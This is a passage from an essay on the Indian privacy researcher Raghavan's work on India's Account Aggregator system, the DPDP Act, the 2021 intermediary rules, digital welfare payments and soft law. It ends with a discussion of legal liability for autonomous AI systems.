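Use then grew considerably. In November 2024 Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who has worked on India's digital infrastructure, wrote in a Mint column carried by Magzter that the system had processed nearly 125 million consents. This cannot be compared directly with Vidhi's figure, because one person may give several consents. Even if each consent had come from a different person, only about 9 per cent of the population would have given one. The count also does not show how many borrowers got a cheaper loan, or any loan.

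The growth weakens one of Raghavan's doubts. She had told Jain that the system had "fundamental economic and operational problems", partly because the rules did not explain what an aggregator could offer customers if it could not use their data. Banks were slow to join. The Tech Panda's *Account Aggregator is emerging as the foundation of India’s open finance architecture* also attributes the slow start to financial institutions that were not ready and to low public awareness. These problems evidently did not stop the system from expanding, although a large number of consents does not mean that aggregators make money.

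Vidhi attributed low adoption to a lack of trust, awareness and clear short-term incentives. It recommended a data protection law and a new governing body, lightly overseen by the finance ministry, with members from the different groups with a stake in the system. Such a body would give customers a say in the rules, which they lacked when lenders drafted the consent requests. It would help less with enforcement unless it could also inspect lenders and punish misuse.

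According to Sahamati, the aggregators' industry alliance, lenders and aggregators must now follow standards for the software through which customers give consent, intended to make each consent informed and secure. These standards may help customers understand a request for data, but they do not reduce the amount of data in an excessive request. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) has also issued new directions for aggregators, so Jain's and Kapoor's criticisms of the rules apply to the earlier version.

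### Consent managers under the DPDP Act

The DPDP Act extends the aggregator idea beyond finance through consent managers, which can handle a person's consents to many kinds of organisation. Much of their design resembles an aggregator's. Under the rules, a consent manager must not be able to read the data that passes through it, must keep records of consents and must avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations that want the data.

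The Act also supplies part of what Raghavan and Singh found missing. Under section 6, consent covers only the personal data necessary for the stated purpose. If a lender needs six months of the tailor's records but asks for five years, the consent covers only the six months, even if the tailor agrees to the full request. But someone still has to decide what is necessary. A lender could claim that every purchase helps predict whether a customer will repay, and the Data Protection Board would normally consider the question only after a complaint.

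People can ask to read a request for consent in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution, which meets one of Jain's recommendations. The rules do less for people without smartphones, because they make a website or app the main way to reach a consent manager and do not require a service by voice or basic phone. The Act also does not stop a lender from turning away someone who withholds records the lender needs.

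It is also unclear, according to SCC Online, whether Account Aggregators, which already do this work under the Reserve Bank's supervision, will need the Board's approval as well. If they do, they could face two sets of rules for the same task, which could raise costs for financial firms.

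## The state's use of personal data: her policy commentary and academic research

After leaving Dvara Research, Raghavan wrote mainly about the state, which holds vast amounts of personal data and also makes the rules for using it. The Future of Privacy Forum interviewed her about those rules when it appointed her in 2021. Her colleague Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna wanted her to follow the PDP Bill, the government's plans to regulate non-personal data, and its new rules for online platforms.

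In the interview, Raghavan said the Puttaswamy judgment had done more than recognise a new right, because people now do so much through digital systems that they need privacy to use their other rights, including life and liberty, free expression and equality. Someone who thinks officials are reading her messages, for example, may stop criticising them. Raghavan also thought the ruling had changed policy debates "overnight". Builders of digital systems had seen privacy safeguards as obstacles to innovation and efficiency, but now had to give the safeguards equal priority.

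She was also hopeful about legislation, arguing that India could have a "late-mover advantage" by copying what had worked in other countries and avoiding their mistakes. She thought India's choices would matter abroad, as the central bank's rules on cross-border payments data had already shown. But she added that legislation had to fit the expectations of Indian users, which researchers were only beginning to document, and that the government's economic, geopolitical and security aims would strongly influence it.

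The bill that she thought might pass in 2021 never became law, and her remark about the government's own aims was a better forecast. The late-mover argument leaves out the fact that Indian agencies and companies kept collecting data in the meantime without a general law to restrain them.

### The 2021 rules for online platforms

Raghavan's first article for the Forum was about the rules for online intermediaries and digital media that the government issued in February 2021. Its title, "Expanding the Boundaries of Executive Power in Digital Regulation", sums up her objection to them.

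An intermediary is a company that carries other people's content, such as a messaging service or a social network. Under India's Information Technology Act 2000, it is generally not liable for what its users post if it meets certain conditions. The government can set some of these conditions without a new Act of Parliament, and in 2021 it added many more. The largest social media companies had to appoint staff responsible for compliance, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*. Opinio Juris' *India's IT Rules, 2021* (2021) objected to several other provisions, including automated filters for some illegal content, emergency orders to block material immediately, and criminal sanctions for intermediaries that did not comply.

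The most disputed provision requires messaging services to identify the "first originator" of certain messages. Police might want this to find the person who started a dangerous rumour. But WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and it can't know in advance which message an official will ask about. To comply, it would need a way to link every message to its first sender, including messages from people nobody suspects. Verfassungsblog's *India's New Intermediary Guidelines* (2021) recounts that by the end of May 2021 the government was in open conflict with WhatsApp, whose opposition it called "misguided".

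The courts have only partly restrained the government. In August 2021 the Bombay High Court suspended two provisions on a code of ethics for online publishers, as JURIST's *India court stays new technology rules for violating free speech* (2021) reported. Seventeen petitions against the rules were still pending in the Delhi High Court in October 2025, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025). By then, besides using the formal blocking procedures, officials could use a government portal called Sahyog to send a company a notice that put its legal protection at risk if it left material up. The social media company X challenged this arrangement in the Karnataka High Court, lost, and said it would appeal.

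In April 2026 the government proposed amendments that would go further, letting it treat ordinary users who comment on the news in the same way as registered news publishers, according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026). Human Rights Watch called on the government to withdraw them. Raghavan's title still fits in light of these later measures, but they are not evidence of what she would say about each of them.

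### Why the government withdrew the PDP Bill

Raghavan's second article, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Are we there yet?*, followed the withdrawal of the PDP Bill in August 2022. India had already abandoned one attempt at a privacy law. An expert committee under A.P. Shah, a retired judge, had recommended legislation in 2012, and three drafts had leaked between 2011 and 2014, but the effort stalled in an election year.

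The government said it withdrew the PDP Bill because the joint parliamentary committee had proposed too many changes, more than 80. Raghavan noted that the government could have worked many of them into the text, and that senior officials had been saying the bill would soon pass. She looked for other explanations in the unresolved disputes.

One dispute over India's data protection bill was about sending data abroad. The bill would have kept some data in India and given the government control over where companies could send it. Global companies objected, as did the United States government, whose trade representative criticised the bill in a 2022 report.

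The bill was also part of a wider conflict between the Indian government and large American technology companies. The government was reconsidering the companies' protection from liability for users' posts, and successive drafts of the bill had added extra oversight of how social media companies used data. The companies also resisted this oversight.

Another dispute was over Section 35, which would have let the government exempt its own agencies from the law. Raghavan warned of a "two-speed" system, with strict duties for companies and much weaker ones for the state. Six members of the joint committee dissented over the section. A 2021 report for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, had also criticised the exemptions.

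Finally, the bill had grown too broad, taking in matters that had little to do with protecting people's privacy. Raghavan called this the "kitchen sink" problem. The bill now covered some non-personal data, even though a separate committee was working on that subject, and it provided for a "sandbox" in which companies could test new products under supervision. The joint committee also wanted to add rules for hardware manufacturers and an Indian alternative to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

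Raghavan treated these disputes as clues to the government's motives, and these clues can be checked against the DPDP Act of 2023. The Act is much shorter than the withdrawn bill and leaves out non-personal data, the sandbox and the payments network. It lets companies send data to any country that the government has not restricted, although the later rules allow the government to make the largest data holders keep specified data in India. It also drops the bill's separate category for social media companies but keeps broad exemptions for the state. The government therefore met most of industry's objections but few of civil society's, so it is unlikely that concern about the exemptions led it to withdraw the bill.

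Anirudh Burman of Carnegie India regarded the withdrawal as pragmatic. Given his earlier objections to the bill's cost and the powers it created, he had reason to prefer starting again to amending an overloaded text. Raghavan agreed that the bill was overloaded, but she put more weight on the loss to Indians, who had a constitutional right to privacy but no meaningful statute to protect it. She also saw a return of the old argument that privacy impedes innovation, only about a year after she had credited the Puttaswamy judgment with changing that debate.

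### The state exemptions in the DPDP Act

In one respect, the DPDP Act gives the state more freedom than the bill that Raghavan criticised. Section 35 of the bill required the government to record its reasons for exempting an agency and to prescribe safeguards and oversight. Section 17 of the Act lets the government exempt an agency on grounds such as national security and public order without doing either. Even public bodies without such an exemption do not have to erase a person's data on request.

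In 2023, Raghavan discussed the newly passed Act on the podcast Serious Privacy with its hosts, Paul Breitbarth and K Royal. Her written criticism of the exemptions dates from 2022 and is about the bill rather than the Act.

In October 2026 the Supreme Court was still considering Venkatesh Nayak's challenge to the Act and its exemptions. The government should easily meet the first two parts of the Puttaswamy test, since it can point to a statute and courts readily accept national security as a legitimate aim. Proportionality will be harder to show. There is good reason to let an intelligence agency refuse a suspect's request to see his file, since the answer could compromise an investigation. But an exemption for the whole agency also covers its records of staff, visitors and people it never suspected, and frees it from the Act's duty to keep those records secure.

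The exemptions have little practical effect yet because the main duties they waive for an agency do not begin until May 2027. The court could decide the case before then.

### How direct benefit transfers work, and fail

Raghavan's doctoral research at LSE, provisionally titled "Socio-legal consequences of the digitalisation of welfare delivery", uses India's direct benefit transfer system as a case study. She asks how law and technology affect each other in such systems, and how this changes the relationship between the state and the individual.

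Take a widow who qualifies for a pension of Rs 800 a month. A typical payment reaches her like this:

1. A local office confirms that she qualifies and records her name, bank details and Aadhaar number.
2. Each month the responsible department puts her on a payment list and sends it to the banking system through the government's payment software.
3. A central directory shows which bank should receive money for her Aadhaar number, and the payment goes there. Some schemes use her account number instead.
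4. The bank adds Rs 800 to her account.
5. She visits a local agent, gives her Aadhaar number and presses her thumb on a scanner. The agent moves the Rs 800 electronically from her account to his own and hands her the cash.

When everything works, a visit to the agent can take less than two minutes. The recipient does not need a bank card or a nearby branch, and no official handles the cash before it reaches her, which removes one opportunity for theft.

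Every step of a cash transfer can fail. The local office may leave a recipient off the register or mistype her Aadhaar number. The directory may point to an account she no longer uses, or one she has never heard of. In 2017, gas subsidies went into accounts at Airtel Payments Bank that many customers did not know they had. Her bank may have frozen the account. At the agent's shop, the internet connection may be down, or the scanner may not recognise her thumbprint because years of manual work have worn it smooth. Srinivasan, Narayanan and colleagues (2014) titled their paper *Is There Such a Thing as a “Direct” Cash Transfer?*, a fair question given how many organisations stand between the treasury and the recipient.

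To the widow, most of these failures look the same, because she leaves without her money. The agent may blame the bank, and the bank may blame the department, whose records show that it sent the payment. She also can't easily avoid the system by withholding her data. The DPDP Act often lets the state use personal data to provide benefits without asking for fresh consent, and refusing wouldn't help someone who needs the pension much.

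### Rules without a statute

In her December 2024 post, Raghavan asked how people in this position can find out why "the computer says no", and who is responsible for giving them their legal entitlements. In her view, part of the difficulty is that Parliament never passed an overarching law for direct benefit transfers. The Prime Minister's Office and other government bodies created the system through executive instructions, and such instructions are still central to running it.

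Lawyers call documents of this kind, such as circulars, manuals, guidelines and lists of frequently asked questions, "soft law". They bind the officials who work under them, but they do not normally give anyone else a right that a court will enforce. If a circular tells officials to correct a failed payment within seven days and they take three months, the widow can complain to the department, but she will struggle to persuade a court to enforce the deadline. Yet the circular may be the only official document that explains how the system works.

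Governments often buy digital systems by contract and see no need for parliamentary debate because they treat the systems as mere tools. Raghavan thinks this is a mistake, because a system's design can determine who gets paid and how they can appeal. Her research also suggested that soft law often changes in step with the technology. Engineers update the software, officials rewrite the guidelines to match, and staff follow the new guidelines. Courts may later consult the same guidelines when they interpret the law. A technical decision can therefore change people's legal position without any legislator having considered it. *Looking back to look ahead*, the closing post of the series she co-edited for Britain's Socio-Legal Studies Association, describes soft law in her research as a vehicle for bringing the values and priorities of technical systems into the law.

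India's rural employment scheme is an example that her post does not discuss. In 2023 the rural development ministry ordered that workers' wages go through the Aadhaar directory instead of directly to their account numbers. It postponed the deadline several times because many workers' records were not ready, then made the change compulsory from January 2024. Workers whose Aadhaar details did not match the bank's could now have trouble getting paid for the same work.

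Raghavan's examples from Europe show that the problem also occurs outside India and in systems that have legislation. In Britain, statute sets out who is entitled to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, but says little about how the digital system that claimants are expected to use should work. The Netherlands had secondary legislation for SyRI, a system that profiled people on benefits and scored how likely they were to commit fraud. A court found that legislation inadequate, and the government stopped using the system. The Dutch case supports her preference for more formal rules, since the challengers had a legal text that a court could measure against people's rights, but it also shows that having legislation is not enough if it is poor.

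There are good reasons to keep some detail in soft law. Raghavan accepts that digital systems change constantly and that legislators cannot define every feature in advance. If the directory is sending pensions to the wrong accounts, a circular can change the procedure in a day, while amending a statute might take a year. Parliament could reasonably guarantee what recipients most need, such as an explanation, a deadline for correcting mistakes and a right of appeal, and leave the software procedures to officials.

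Indian welfare recipients also have some legal protection. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 governs the use of Aadhaar for many benefits, some welfare schemes have their own statutes, and anyone can ask a High Court to review arbitrary treatment by the state. But a court case would cost the widow far more than the Rs 800 she is missing. From May 2027, the rules under the DPDP Act will also set standards for the accuracy and security of the data the state uses to provide benefits, including benefits that rest only on executive policy. These standards should help if a clerk has mistyped her number, but they will help less if her data is correct and the scanner cannot read her thumb.

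All of this comes from work in progress. Raghavan wrote the post more than a year before she is known to have submitted the thesis, and her conclusions may have changed since. LSE's list of 2025 theses includes one by her co-editor Alexandra Sinclair, on judicial review of automated administration, but not Raghavan's.

### Liability for autonomous decision systems

At UCL, Raghavan's work on who is responsible when a system fails has moved from public law to private law. A pensioner who challenges the state usually wants it to correct a decision and pay what it owes. Private law determines who must compensate someone for harm, under the rules on negligence, contracts and defective products. According to UCL's advertisement for the post, the project's researchers aim to develop tools that assess the decisions of machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from data, and trace failures to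 their root causes. They then want to use these tools to work out legal principles for dividing liability among the people who make and operate a faulty system. Raghavan's own view of how liability should be divided is not clear from these aims.

Legal responsibility is hard to assign when several organisations may have contributed to the same failure. If a hospital's system misses a tumour on a scan, the cause could be poor data from a supplier, a flaw in the developer's model, or a doctor who ignored a warning. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed such cases in a statement on English law. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) gives its date of issue as 7 July 2026. The statement is the taskforce's work, not Raghavan's. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem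 for English law* reports that the taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and sees particular difficulty in unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and users' limited control. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce concluded that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously. The courts will still have to decide individual cases, and an injured patient may struggle to prove whether the data, the model or the doctor was at fault.
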